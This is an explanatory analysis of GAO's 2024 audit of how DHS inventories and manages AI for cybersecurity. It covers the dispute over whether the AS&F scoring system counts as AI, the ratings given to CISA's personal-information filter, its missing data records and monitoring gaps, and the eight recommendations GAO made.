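# GAO's 2024 review of how the Department of Homeland Security uses AI for cybersecurity

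## What GAO examined and how it judged it

In February 2024 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published an audit of how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses artificial intelligence for cybersecurity. DHS's public list of its AI systems named two for cybersecurity, but the staff who ran one of them said it was not AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The other is a filter that looks for personal information in reports of cyber threats. It fully met four of eleven selected accountability practices, met five to varying degrees and did not meet two.

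GAO examines, on behalf of Congress, how federal agencies spend public money and whether their programs do what they should. DHS leads the federal effort to defend critical US infrastructure against cyberattacks. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates that defense across the government and runs both systems on the list.

Both belong to a larger CISA service, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). DHS built AIS after Congress directed it, in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, to create a way to share information on cyber threats in real time. Companies, US agencies and foreign governments use it to exchange cyber threat indicators, which are technical details that help to recognize an attack, such as a malicious web address. The indicators are machine-readable, so participants' computers can exchange them without anyone having to write or read a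 bulletin.

Personal information gets into these reports easily. If a company reports a fraudulent email, the sender's address may be the most useful detail, while the name of the employee who opened the message probably helps nobody. The 2015 act permits AIS to share personally identifiable information (PII) that relates directly to a threat, and CISA officials told GAO that such details can help users understand an indicator. A filter that removed every name and address would therefore delete useful evidence. Automated PII Detection, the system GAO rated, flags possible PII, and a CISA analyst then decides whether the flag is correct and whether to share the information. The other system, Automated Scoring and Feedback (AS&F), adds information such as a confidence score to participants' submissions.

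### The duty to publish an inventory

GAO found the two cybersecurity entries in DHS's public inventory of its AI uses. Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, required federal agencies to publish these inventories, leaving out classified and sensitive uses as well as research and development. Officials call each entry a "use case", which can be just part of a system. Both cybersecurity entries were components of AIS. DHS published its first inventory in 2022, with 21 entries.

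Congress made AI inventories a statutory duty for agencies in December 2022 with the Advancing American AI Act. The Act's inventory section, titled *Agency Inventories and Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* in the U.S. Code, covers both current and planned uses. Agencies must share their inventories with one another and release them to the public, as far as the rules on privacy, law enforcement and national security allow. The Defense Department is exempt. The statutory duty lasts five years and expires around the start of 2028 unless Congress renews it.

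The current guidance is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, issued in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. Under the memorandum, signed by OMB director Russell Vought (2025), every agency outside the Defense Department and the intelligence services must inventory its AI at least once a year, send the result to OMB and post a public version. A Chief AI Officer in each agency keeps the list. The memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration but kept its inventory requirement, as Brookings noted in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. DHS cites the 2020 order, the 2022 act and the 2025 memorandum as the basis of its current inventory, in a statement quoted in the *Glossary* of the unofficial site DHS AI Explorer.

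The reporting rules affect how well anyone can use an inventory as GAO did. For the 2025 round, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told agencies to include a use when in doubt and not to withhold an entry from the public to avoid embarrassment. The reporting form has fields for the data behind a model and whether the use involves PII. But OMB also let agencies report some common uses of commercial software collectively, including AI that manages security controls. An auditor using today's inventories could find less about such tools than about a system with its own entry. The exception does not cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Government Executive (2026) reported 445 high-impact entries across the government.

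Even a diligent agency can have trouble deciding what to report. Agencies have been confused in the past about how to handle research projects, for instance, and FedScoop has warned that some year-to-year changes reflect only better reporting.

GAO's report also cites a later order, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, on the safe development and use of AI. President Biden issued it more than a year after the audit began, and GAO did not assess DHS against it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation does not affect the validity of the audit's findings, because the inventory requirement came from the 2020 order and GAO based its ratings mainly on its own standard.

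### The AI Accountability Framework

That standard is the AI Accountability Framework, which GAO published in June 2021 for managers who run AI systems and for the auditors who check on them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) sets out 31 "key practices" under four principles:

- Governance covers the processes for managing and overseeing a system, including its goals and who answers for it.
- Data covers the quality, reliability and representativeness of the information that goes into it.
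- Performance is about whether the results fit the program's objectives.
- Monitoring is about whether the system stays reliable and relevant over time.

To write its AI Accountability Framework, GAO conducted 34 interviews, reviewed 68 publications and held a two-day forum in September 2020 with 23 experts from government, industry, universities and nonprofits. GAO called a practice "key" only if at least two independent sources said it was important for putting AI to use. It then applied its professional judgment and sent a draft to the forum's participants for comment. This is a reasonable way to find out what informed people recommend, but it is weaker evidence that a practice makes a system work better, because two sources can agree on advice that nobody has tested.

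Each practice comes with questions to ask and procedures for answering them. Practice 2.1, for example, is to document the sources and origins of the data used to develop a model. Its three questions are how the agency has recorded where the data came from and what happened to them, what processes it has for collecting, storing and changing data, and how well the data suit the purpose. To answer them, the auditor collects data management plans and provenance records (histories of the data), reviews whether they clearly identify the sources, and interviews the people in charge of the data. The procedures for the other practices follow the same order. GAO took the questions from the forum, the interviews and the literature, and based the procedures on the kinds of evidence accepted under its general auditing standards.

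GAO acknowledged the framework's limits at the time. It does not set an acceptable level of performance, which depends on the use, and not every practice applies to every system. It also has no specific criteria for assessing cybersecurity or privacy risks, which makes it a slightly awkward fit for this review, where GAO applied it to a privacy filter inside a cybersecurity service.

Candice Wright, one of the two GAO directors responsible for the audit, told Federal News Network that it was "a first attempt" to apply the framework. She said it seemed a good time to look at what agencies were doing with AI because they had begun to publish their inventories.

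### How GAO ran the audit

From September 2022 to February 2024, GAO examined how far DHS had verified the accuracy of its inventory of AI for cybersecurity and how far it had followed selected practices from the framework in managing that AI.

To examine DHS's AI inventory, GAO picked out the cybersecurity entries in the 2022 version. It read the department's instructions to its component agencies and the forms those agencies had filled in. It also interviewed officials at CISA and the Chief Technology Officer Directorate (CTOD), the DHS office that compiles the inventory, about how entries are added. The inventory had grown to 50 entries by November 2023, but GAO continued to use the 2022 version.

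GAO had planned to examine both systems for its second objective, but it examined only Automated PII Detection after CISA staff said that AS&F was not AI. GAO collected the system's technical specifications, workflows and test plans, along with strategic plans and agency guidance. It also interviewed officials from CISA's Cybersecurity Division, Office of Privacy, and Mission Engineering, the subdivision that designed and developed the system.

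GAO chose eleven of the framework's 31 practices on three criteria. Together they had to span all four principles, they had to suit an early stage of AI adoption, and they had to be highly relevant to this particular use. It then dropped some of the questions under those practices because of the nature of the system. A comparison of the two GAO documents shows where the weight fell:

| Principle | Practices in the framework | Practices GAO applied | Questions GAO used, of those the framework lists for these practices |
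|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 9 | Clear goals; roles and responsibilities; stakeholder involvement; technical specifications; compliance | 19 of 20 |
| Data | 8 | Sources; reliability | 2 of 7 |
| Performance | 9 | Component documentation; system documentation; human supervision | 8 of 9 |
| Monitoring | 5 | Planning | 3 of 4 |

Governance accounted for almost half of the practices and well over half of the questions. Data, where GAO later found the most serious gaps, accounted for two practices, with one question each.

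GAO rated each practice on a five-step scale. Its "key considerations" are the questions it had kept from the framework:

- *Fully implemented*: DHS could show that it had "fully or largely addressed" these questions.
- *Mostly implemented*: DHS had evidence of addressing most of them.
- *Partially implemented*: DHS had evidence for at least some.
- *Minimally implemented*: DHS had evidence for at least one.
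- *Not implemented*: DHS had no evidence for any.

Applying these tests takes a good deal of judgment, because GAO gave no numerical cut-offs and the line between "largely" and "most", or between "some" and "at least one", is not obvious. The scale also works differently depending on how many questions a practice has. Clear goals had six, enough for every step of the scale to be used. The two data practices had only one each, which makes the scale close to pass or fail, since an agency that has addressed the only question has addressed some, most and all of them.

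One analyst wrote a justification for each rating, and a second analyst reviewed whether the justification was sufficient. This guards against unsupported ratings. Having two analysts rate the evidence separately and compare results would have given some idea of how much the ratings depend on who makes them.

This kind of review can establish whether an agency has evidence that it followed a practice. Such evidence matters because a manager who cannot produce a test plan or a record of the training data has little basis for vouching for the system, and an outsider has even less. But the lowest rating does not distinguish between staff who never did the work and staff who did it but kept no record.

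The design cannot establish how well the filter works, and the eleven practices GAO assessed leave out two in its framework that come closer to measuring this. Under practice 3.3, auditors run test cases through a model and check its statistical performance, including precision (here, the share of the filter's flags that are correct) and recall (the share of the actual PII that it catches). Under practice 3.7, auditors ask what testing the agency has done to find a system's errors and limitations, including deliberate attempts to make it fail. The score of four out of eleven is therefore not an accuracy rate, and a filter could miss many names or catch nearly all of them regardless of how well it is documented.

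## Whether the systems in the inventory were AI

CTOD, which compiled the inventory, and the CISA staff who ran AS&F disagreed about whether AS&F was AI. The disagreement came out about ten months into GAO's audit.

### How 79 submissions became 21 entries

DHS's component agencies submitted 79 uses of AI to CTOD. CTOD removed 58 that fell outside the 2020 executive order or the federal Chief Information Officers Council's guidance for it, such as uses that a component had flagged as sensitive or that were purely research and development. The remaining 21 were published, including the two for cybersecurity. GAO does not break down the removals by reason.

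GAO's account of CTOD's other checks is a little unclear. CTOD officials compared the descriptions of the submitted uses with the legal definition of AI and talked to the components' experts to learn more. But the officials also told GAO that they had relied on the components' judgment and had not confirmed that the uses were AI. They said they had checked the submissions against "relevant law and policy" without explaining which. CTOD probably checked whether a system that matched the description would count as AI, but not whether the description was true. Such a check would catch an ordinary database that a component described as a database, but not one it described as machine learning.

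CTOD sometimes asked components for revisions, but some did not reply or did not approve the changes CTOD had made.

CTOD officials also pointed to the department's existing reviews of IT purchases and programs. Those reviews use seven criteria: risk management, performance risk, human capital, requirements and delivery, IT governance, contracts and acquisition, and cybersecurity and privacy. A program could receive the same ratings on all seven whether or not it used AI. GAO found that nothing in the acquisition framework specifically addressed whether a system was AI.

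### The dispute over AS&F

AS&F adds to a cyber threat indicator an "opinion" value, which shows whether other sources available to an organization back up the information, and a confidence score, which shows how sure the submitter is that it is correct. A company that receives more indicators than it can investigate can use these values to decide which to investigate first. DHS developed AS&F in 2015, and the latest version had been running for less than six months when the department compiled its 2022 inventory.

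In July 2023, after a series of interviews and requests for documents, CISA staff told GAO that they did not consider AS&F to be AI because the agency had not developed or implemented it as an AI component. Mission Engineering staff added that they did not understand how to remove a system from the inventory. They had left that to the offices of CISA's technical director and chief technology officer. CTOD officials said they had included AS&F because it met the executive order's broad definition of AI. AS&F was still on the public inventory in November 2023.

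DHS's own description of the system contradicts the CISA staff. According to DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, a web page the department had archived by January 2025, AS&F "uses artificial intelligence / machine learning" when CISA runs it, to help classify indicators by confidence and opinion. The listed techniques are descriptive analysis, machine learning and natural language processing, which is software for handling ordinary text. The page marks a tool for analyzing surveys as no longer in use, but the AS&F entry has no such mark and no correction.

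The two accounts seem to contradict each other. The entry first describes AS&F as an algorithm that any organization can use to enrich its indicators, and it mentions machine learning only in connection with CISA's own use. The staff may have meant the scoring method, which need not involve any learning, while the entry's writer meant the software CISA ran. But the staff also told GAO that CISA had not implemented AS&F as AI, which seems to rule out this explanation. Unless the system changed in the meantime, someone at DHS was wrong about what it contained.

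### Testing AS&F against the legal definition

The executive order borrows its definition of AI from the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. The definition has five parts, any of which appears to be enough:

- a system that handles varying and unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learns from experience and improves with data;
- a system that solves tasks calling for human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action;
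- a system whose designers meant it to think or act like a human, such as a neural network;
- a set of techniques, machine learning among them, for approximating a cognitive task;
- a system whose designers meant it to act rationally, such as a software agent or robot that pursues goals by perceiving, planning and acting.

If the archived entry is right, AS&F is AI under the fourth part, because CISA was using machine learning to approximate a cognitive task, deciding how far to trust a report. AS&F may also meet the first part by learning from data. Nothing in DHS's description suggests a machine that thinks like a human or an agent that pursues goals, but AS&F would not have to be either to count as AI.

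AS&F could still qualify as AI under the act if the CISA staff are right that it applies fixed rules, such as raising a score when a second source reports the same malicious address. The act gives machine learning only as an example of a technique for approximating a cognitive task, and an analyst uses cognition to weigh one source against another. AS&F also has to handle whatever participants send in, which is arguably unpredictable.

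This reading would count almost anything as AI, including a spam filter that uses a hand-written list of banned words and a spreadsheet that ranks job applicants. CTOD's position is legally defensible, but an inventory based on it would not help anyone tell AI from ordinary software.

The CISA staff's objection that the agency had not developed or implemented AS&F as AI is also incomplete. The developers' intent matters where the act refers to a system's design, but a system that learns from data or solves a task requiring human-like cognition is AI under the act regardless of that intent.

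CTOD defended the AS&F entry using the 2019 act's definition of AI. GAO rejected the entry but does not report testing AS&F against that definition. GAO's own AI Accountability Framework, published earlier, describes AI more broadly than the act does.

### From one entry to the whole inventory

GAO concluded that the inclusion of AS&F "raises questions about the overall reliability" of DHS's inventory. The argument for this has four premises, the last of which GAO leaves unstated:

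1. Agencies must check the quality of information before they publish it. GAO takes this from OMB's guidelines, under which public information should be accurate, reliable and unbiased.
2. CTOD had no step for confirming that a submission was AI. It relied on the components and on IT reviews that did not address the question.
3. AS&F got onto the list even though it was not AI, according to CISA staff.
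4. The other entries went through the same process.

If all four are true, nobody outside the components can be confident that a given entry is AI. GAO recommended that DHS add the missing check, and DHS agreed.

GAO looked at only two of the 21 entries, which it picked because they concerned cybersecurity and not at random. Everyone agreed that one of them, Automated PII Detection, was AI. The number of wrongly listed systems could therefore be anything from zero, if CTOD was right about the other entry, AS&F, to 20. That range is too wide to be a useful estimate of an error rate, but GAO did not offer one. Its argument rests mostly on the missing check, which CTOD officials admitted. Failing to check whether listed systems are AI is a problem even if a review finds only one doubtful entry.

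GAO's reliance on what staff told it is a more serious weakness. In its summary, GAO attributes the claim about AS&F to officials, but in the body of the audit it states flatly that the system "did not have the characteristics of AI", and on its web page for the audit it writes "we found 1 isn't AI". The only support GAO gives is the CISA staff's statement. People who run a system usually know what is in it, so their statement is good evidence. But it also ended GAO's examination of AS&F, which is a reason to want a second source, such as a design document. There is no evidence that the staff made the statement to end the examination.

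The dispute may be entirely about the definition of AI. If CTOD read the law correctly, AS&F belonged on the list, and GAO has no example to support its finding that the cybersecurity inventory "is not accurate". This objection is strong, but it does not fully clear DHS. A broad definition can justify listing a system that follows fixed rules, but not the claim that such a system uses machine learning. So if the CISA staff were right, DHS had published a false description of AS&F under any definition of AI. It would arguably be worse if they were wrong, because the people running a federal cybersecurity service would have misunderstood their own software.

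GAO established that DHS had no reliable way to settle such a disagreement. It did not establish that AS&F was not AI.

### Required information

An inventory that lists only AI can still be a poor guide to what an agency is doing if, for instance, its entries are incomplete. In December 2023, two months before the DHS audit, GAO published a review of AI at 23 civilian agencies. Twenty of them had submitted inventories, with 1,241 uses in total. Each entry was supposed to include identifying details, a contact, a summary, the stage of development and whether the agency could release it to the public. Five agencies had given full information for every use, and the other 15 had gaps or errors in their inventories.

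DHS was one of the 15 agencies. GAO faulted it for entering stages of development that were not among the permitted answers, for including research and development, and for including uses that the department later decided were not AI. Other agencies made similar errors. The State Department removed 15 uses from its inventory after deciding that they were not AI, and the Department of Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" as a stage of development. Veterans Affairs officials said that none of the options fitted and that the form had no "other" option, so some of these errors may be due more to the form's design than to carelessness by staff.

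GAO's reports are not entirely consistent here. The December review names 13 agencies that left out required information, and DHS is not among them, but the February 2024 audit cites that review as evidence that DHS did leave some out. GAO also faulted DHS in December for listing research, then reported in February that CTOD had removed purely research uses, though CTOD may have missed a few.

GAO recommended that DHS supply all the required information and follow the instructions. DHS responded in March 2024 with its 2023 inventory, but GAO still found gaps in it. The recommendation was still open in July 2025, when GAO listed it in *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2025), a letter to the department's chief information officer. In February 2026, GAO found that DHS's latest inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information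 in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

This is progress, but a complete entry can still be wrong. The archived AS&F entry has a summary, a list of techniques, a stage of development and a contact address, with nothing obviously missing, yet CISA's own staff disputed its central claim.

### Omitted uses

GAO started from the published list, so its audit could identify systems wrongly included but not those DHS had left out. The department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, examined omissions in an audit released in early 2025. The audit found that DHS had left 66 uses in its internal inventory out of its public reporting without a formal justification, according to EconoTimes. That is more than the whole public inventory contained in November 2023. The omissions included a facial recognition system at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to Nextgov's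 *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). DHS had also documented 13 uses at least a year late, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*.

Some of the 66 omissions may well have qualified for an exemption, so the figure is not a count of unlawful omissions. DHS's *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2024) leaves out, for example, sensitive uses, national security systems, and unmodified commercial software for routine work. But without a formal justification for each omission, an outsider cannot tell whether it was a legitimate exemption, an oversight, or a decision to hide something.

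The Inspector General also traced the problem to a cause similar to the one GAO had found. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* quotes the finding that DHS and its components lacked "a formalized process to identify, review, and validate data" for their AI reporting. This finding supports GAO's doubts about the whole inventory better than AS&F does, because it comes from different auditors and does not depend on how AI is defined. The Inspector General called on CTOD to ensure that the department's AI data were accurate and on the components to follow a common process for tracking AI. DHS officials agreed with the findings, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds*.

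The inventory has grown substantially since GAO examined it. The component totals in DHS's 2024 version add up to 197 uses, while Hysen (2024), then the department's chief information officer, counted 158 active ones in *AI at DHS*. CISA had 15 of the 197, but that total does not show whether AS&F was still among them. Nextgov counted 238 entries in the January 2026 inventory. More than half came from ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), and ICE's number had nearly doubled in a year. Part of the overall growth reflects fuller reporting, since DHS deliberately broadened the inventory in 2024.

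Late entries and unexplained removals have continued. DHS revised its inventory in mid-2026, and a critic quoted by FedScoop complained that a high-impact tool for immigration interviews had been running for a year before DHS listed it. In the same update, DHS removed its entry for AskTSA without giving a reason. AskTSA, an assistant for airport security staff who answer the public's questions, had been in use since December 2024.

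### What an entry tells the public

Most recent criticism is about how little information the entries contain. Mobile Fortify is an ICE app that sends facial images, fingerprints and photos of identity documents to CBP's matching systems. DHS classes it as high-impact, and the inventory form includes a question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights. The answer in the June 2026 update, as quoted by EconoTimes, is that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". DHS gives no results from the monitoring and no error rate. According to ICE's entry, the agency does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models.

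Rachel Levinson-Waldman and Eoghan Stafford argued in *Just Security* in October 2026 that the public cannot assess the risks and effects of particular systems from entries like this. This is consistent with GAO's finding that the required information was there, because an agency can answer every question on the form without publishing evidence of how well a system works. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution was less critical, telling FedScoop that the inventory was "a window in" but also showed how much the people filling it out varied.

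The January 2026 inventory was the first in which DHS named the data company Palantir as a supplier, FedScoop reported. Palantir's technology is part of ELITE, which extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants to help ICE officers find people. AI of this kind is high-impact by default, but DHS decided that ELITE was not. The department says officers review the leads before acting on them. The decision about ELITE matters more than the one about AS&F did, because high-impact systems need testing before deployment, an impact assessment and human oversight.

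## How the personal-information filter measured against eleven practices

With Automated PII Detection, CISA no longer has analysts check everything that might be PII. This affects how to read GAO's ratings, because several of the gaps GAO found make it hard to tell what drawbacks that decision has had.

### How the filter works

Email addresses and Social Security numbers have fixed formats, so a computer can find most of them with a simple pattern. Names are harder to find because a word like "Jordan" can be a person ("Jordan opened the attachment") or a country ("a server in Jordan"). Automated PII Detection uses named entity recognition, a language-processing technique that finds the names of people, places and organizations in a text and labels each one by type. According to DHS's archived inventory entry, the filter combines this technique with thresholds based on privacy guidance to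 decide what to flag.

The analyst who reviews a flag gets computer-generated guidance on which parts of the submission may be PII. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS)* (2016) lists four possible outcomes. If the analyst finds no PII in the field, or only PII that relates directly to the threat, the analyst shares the field unchanged. If the field contains both related and unrelated PII, the analyst deletes the unrelated PII and shares the rest. If all the PII is unrelated, the analyst deletes it from the submission.

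Under the 2016 design, AIS sent out the indicator before the analyst's review was finished, with placeholder text in the flagged field. It sent an updated version once the review was complete.

Privacy experts can also review the decisions of the filter and the analysts. DHS says the system learns from the feedback of analysts and privacy experts, so an analyst's rejection of a flag may make similar flags less likely.

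### Why analysts no longer see every case

At first, staff reviewed every submission that contained potential PII. CISA changed the rules because there was too much data to keep doing this, according to CISA documents that GAO examined. The filter now sends an indicator to an analyst only if a single field contains more than one type of PII.

Here is an invented example. A company reports a fraudulent email, and its submission has two fields of ordinary text:

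- Field A: "Reported by Maria Lopez, m.lopez@example.com"
- Field B: "Maria Lopez opened the attachment"

Field A contains a name and an email address, which are two types of PII, so the filter sends the submission to an analyst. The analyst sees that both details belong to the victim and deletes them. Field B contains only a name, so it does not trigger a review, though it is arguably more embarrassing for Lopez. The analyst might notice field B while dealing with field A, but no analyst would have seen it if the company had sent it alone.

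GAO does not say what happens to a field like B. Sharing it unchanged would let every AIS participant learn who fell for the email. Automatically deleting lone names would protect Lopez's privacy, but it would also remove a lone name that was the attacker's alias.

The rule reduces false positives, in which the filter mistakes something else for PII. A field with one apparent name is probably more likely to be a mistake than a field with a name next to an email address, and CISA documented that changes to its screening rules reduced false positives. But the rule could increase false negatives, in which unneeded PII goes out to participants unnoticed, because it also keeps analysts from seeing some genuine cases.

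The rule also depends on how many types of PII a field contains, regardless of how sensitive they are. As GAO describes it, a field containing only a Social Security number, or only a list of 50 names, would not go to an analyst. Other checks might catch some of these fields. In 2016, before the rule existed, DHS listed pattern matching among its safeguards, and AIS automatically deleted any field not on an approved list. But DHS also acknowledged then that its automated and manual checks might still miss some unrelated PII.

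### The eleven ratings

GAO rated CISA's management of the filter as follows:

| Practice | Rating | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder involvement | Fully | From 2015, CISA consulted other departments, companies and civil liberties groups, including through public workshops and requests for comment. |
| Technical specifications | Fully | CISA documented the specifications and how they served the filter's goals. Officials justified its limitations in detecting PII. |
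| Compliance | Fully | CISA identified the relevant laws. DHS produced a privacy impact assessment and conducted privacy reviews every two years. Officials said they had reviewed changes to AIS in 2016 and before the 2022 version. |
| Human supervision | Fully | CISA had written procedures for analysts and policies for making sure that analysts followed them. |
| Clear goals | Mostly | CISA set goals for speed and privacy, published them and estimated the resources it needed. It measured accuracy but not timeliness. |
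| Component documentation | Mostly | CISA compared several language-processing tools before choosing one. It did not document whether it had optimized the settings. |
| Roles and responsibilities | Partially | A general project management process described roles within Mission Engineering, but not for this filter or for other offices. |
| Monitoring plan | Partially | CISA had a monitoring plan for AIS, with no procedures or frequencies for the filter. |
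| System documentation | Minimally | CISA recorded some results, including fewer false positives, but not its testing methods before deployment, the limitations it found or any corrective actions. |
| Data sources | Not | CISA had no record of where the development data came from. |
| Data reliability | Not | Officials knew of no assessment of the data. |

GAO was not entirely consistent about what counted as evidence, though the differences are mostly defensible. For compliance, it accepted work that covered AIS as a whole, such as the privacy impact assessment. For the resources part of clear goals, it accepted a cost estimate for the National Cybersecurity Protection System, the larger program that includes AIS. But for testing and monitoring, it marked CISA down because most of the records were about AIS and not the filter. Privacy law applies to the whole service that collects the information,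 so an assessment of AIS covers the filter too. But testing whether AIS can exchange indicators does not show whether the filter recognizes names.

"Mostly implemented" understates CISA's gap under clear goals, because the filter is meant to save time and CISA had no metric for timeliness. Officials told GAO that screening would take longer without the filter. CISA's Office of Privacy did track accuracy, including how often the filter correctly flagged indicators and sent them for review. But CISA had cut back human review to cope with the volume of data, and it could not show how much faster it was sharing indicators as a result. Officials replied that DHS continuously assesses controls that may affect timeliness, which is hard to check without a metric.

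Officials said they briefed other offices, such as the Office of Privacy, about who was responsible for what. A briefing may be enough while everyone agrees, but it would help less if, for example, the Office of Privacy wanted a stricter threshold and Mission Engineering objected.

The full rating for human supervision is a little generous. The written procedures apply once an indicator reaches an analyst, and CISA's rule change reduced the number that did. GAO accepted that CISA had considered how much human involvement was appropriate, but it does not report CISA's reasoning or any evidence about the cases analysts no longer see.

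### The missing data records

CISA could not tell GAO what data it had used to develop the filter. The people involved were no longer available, and CISA kept records for only three years, but development had begun in 2015. Officials thought the data may have included fabricated names, email addresses and Social Security numbers, and they still considered it adequate for the purpose.

Using fabricated data would be acceptable. In its AI Accountability Framework, GAO describes synthetic data, which imitate the features of real data, as a way to preserve privacy. They would also spare CISA from collecting thousands of real Social Security numbers to build a tool for protecting them. But the filter's performance would depend on how closely the fabricated data resembled real submissions. If the names were mostly common English ones, for example, the filter might work badly on many others, which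 matters because AIS has foreign participants. GAO warns in the framework that models tend to perform poorly on whatever their training data underrepresent. Without records, CISA would have trouble ruling out this problem or finding its cause.

Even if the records had survived, the two data ratings would have been an incomplete check on the data. GAO kept the framework's reliability question about whether the data were accurate, complete and valid, but dropped the one about whether they represented the relevant population. It also left out a practice on assessing synthetic data, which would have been especially relevant to this filter.

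The retention policy partly excuses the missing records. Under a three-year limit, records from 2015 would have been gone by about 2018, well before GAO published its framework and before DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020) told components to make training data accessible to a system's managers and operators where practicable. In any case, that instruction applied to proposals to use AI, not to systems already running.

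But GAO found that CISA kept updating the filter, as recently as May 2022, a few months before the audit began, so CISA should still have had records of any new data it used for those updates. If the system learns from analysts' feedback, as DHS claims in its inventory entry, the analysts' decisions are also training data, and CISA was presumably still collecting them during the audit. GAO does not raise either point.

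### One test of the detection itself

CISA gave GAO five test reports and seven "tickets" that documented changes. Most of the testing concerned AIS as a whole. Two reports concerned the filter, and one of those tested the human review function. Only the other covered detection performance, based on tests that CISA ran after it had put the software into use. That report gave results but no limitations or corrective actions.

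CISA had no record of how it had tested the filter before relying on it to determine what analysts would see. A test after deployment is still useful, and the results may have been good.

Which version CISA tested is also unclear. GAO says the most recent version, which has the rule about multiple types of PII, was deployed in 2018. But GAO also reports the May 2022 changes, and DHS told GAO that the latest version had been running for less than six months when the department compiled its 2022 inventory. CISA probably kept the 2018 rule and updated the software around it, perhaps for the new version of AIS launched in 2022. GAO says only that the performance test came after the 2018 deployment, so the test may not cover the software that was running during the audit.

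CISA's evidence about optimization was also weak. The agency supplied screenshots showing that changes such as adding memory had reduced processing time, but GAO could not verify that the screenshots came from work on the filter.

A senior CTOD official defended the thin documentation by saying that the department had followed its existing acquisition processes, which did not require this level of detail, and that the filter was older than federal guidance on AI. GAO responded to the second point by noting that CISA updated the filter in May 2022, when the 2020 executive order, DHS's strategy and GAO's own framework were all in place. This is a good answer for whatever CISA changed in 2022, but it does not show that anyone broke a rule in 2018.

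On the acquisition processes, GAO pointed to DHS's own strategy, which requires components that operate AI to "continually validate the performance" of their systems and act on bias or other unintended outcomes. This answer is less direct, because an agency could validate a system without keeping the test reports, though it is hard to see how CISA could demonstrate the validation without them. GAO did not cite a more relevant passage in the strategy, where DHS says that documenting engineering and operating practices makes it easier to give assurances about a system's integrity.

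### Monitoring AIS without a plan for the filter

CISA had a written plan for checking that AIS was operating as intended, but it did not cover the filter. Officials told GAO that they do not develop specific plans for smaller components. They said, however, that an operations team continuously monitors all of CISA's live systems, that CISA runs synthetic data through the detection function to make sure it still works, and that the Office of Privacy regularly reviews how CISA handles PII in its cybersecurity work.

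The filter merits a separate plan, unlike most small pieces of software, because its failures are hard to notice. Participants will probably find out quickly if AIS stops exchanging indicators, but if the filter stops recognizing some kinds of names, AIS keeps running and analysts have less to review. A test with made-up names would catch a complete breakdown, but it could miss a gradual decline as real submissions become less like the test data. GAO's framework has a separate practice for this problem, known as drift, but GAO did not apply it to the filter.

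GAO replied by again citing DHS's strategy, this time a passage requiring components to have measures to "regularly monitor AI systems for potential bias and error". The passage makes no exception for small components, though it does not require a separate document for each one. GAO objected that the AIS plan contained no procedures or schedule for the filter. It did not ask for a separate document, and CISA could probably have fixed the omission with a page or two.

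### How accurate the filter is

GAO published no error rate for the filter, no count of the PII it had missed and no other figures from CISA's evaluations. CISA must have had some, since GAO says it had compared the accuracy of several tools, tracked correct flags, recorded a fall in false positives and run at least one performance test.

Much of that work seems to have been about what the filter flags. Counting what it misses takes more work, because someone has to read a sample of the submissions it let through. In 2016, DHS promised a similar check, in which it would periodically review indicators it had already shared and send corrections if it found unrelated PII in them. The 2015 act also requires the government's privacy reports to include the number of notices issued over failures to remove such information. GAO credits DHS with conducting the privacy reviews but does not give that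 number, which would only be a minimum because undetected failures don't lead to notices.

Even the fall in false positives is hard to interpret without a count of misses, because a filter can produce fewer false positives by getting better at recognizing PII or just by flagging less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the filter flags 1,000 fields as possible names and sends them all to analysts, and that 100 are genuine PII. Then 10% of the flags are correct. If a stricter rule sends analysts only 60 of those fields, 50 of them genuine, false positives fall from 900 to 10 and 83% of the flags are correct, but analysts no longer see half of the genuine cases.

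## The eight recommendations and what became of them

GAO ended the audit with eight recommendations, and DHS agreed to all of them. By the government shutdown of autumn 2025, GAO had marked all eight as closed and implemented, based on evidence that DHS produced between September 2024 and January 2025. Most of that evidence matches what GAO asked for. The clearest exception is the evidence for the recommendation about the missing development data, which GAO closed based on a description of different data.

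### What GAO asked for and what DHS promised

| No. | Addressed to | Action GAO asked for | Practice it answers (rating) | DHS's promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DHS Chief Technology Officer | Add steps to verify the accuracy of inventory submissions | None (concerns the inventory) | Further update a review process that CTOD had already changed in fall 2023 |
| 2 | Director of CISA | Develop metrics for all the filter's goals | Clear goals (mostly) | Develop the metrics and a way to track them |
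| 3 | Director of CISA | Define the roles, responsibilities and delegated authority of everyone overseeing the filter | Roles and responsibilities (partially) | Write a document defining roles and responsibilities |
| 4 | Director of CISA | Document the sources and origins of the data used to develop the filter | Data sources (not) | Document them |
| 5 | Director of CISA | Assess and document the reliability of the data used to improve the filter | Data reliability (not) | Assess and document it |
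| 6 | Director of CISA | Document the process for optimizing the filter's elements | Component documentation (mostly) | Write a document defining the process |
| 7 | Director of CISA | Document testing methods, limitations and corrective actions | System documentation (minimally) | Write test planning documents |
| 8 | Director of CISA | Set procedures and frequencies for monitoring the filter | Monitoring plan (partially) | Add them to the AIS monitoring plans |

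Recommendations 2 to 8 each address one of the seven practices that CISA had not fully implemented. GAO rated human supervision as fully implemented, so it made no recommendation on that practice and never asked CISA to reconsider sending analysts only the fields with more than one type of PII.

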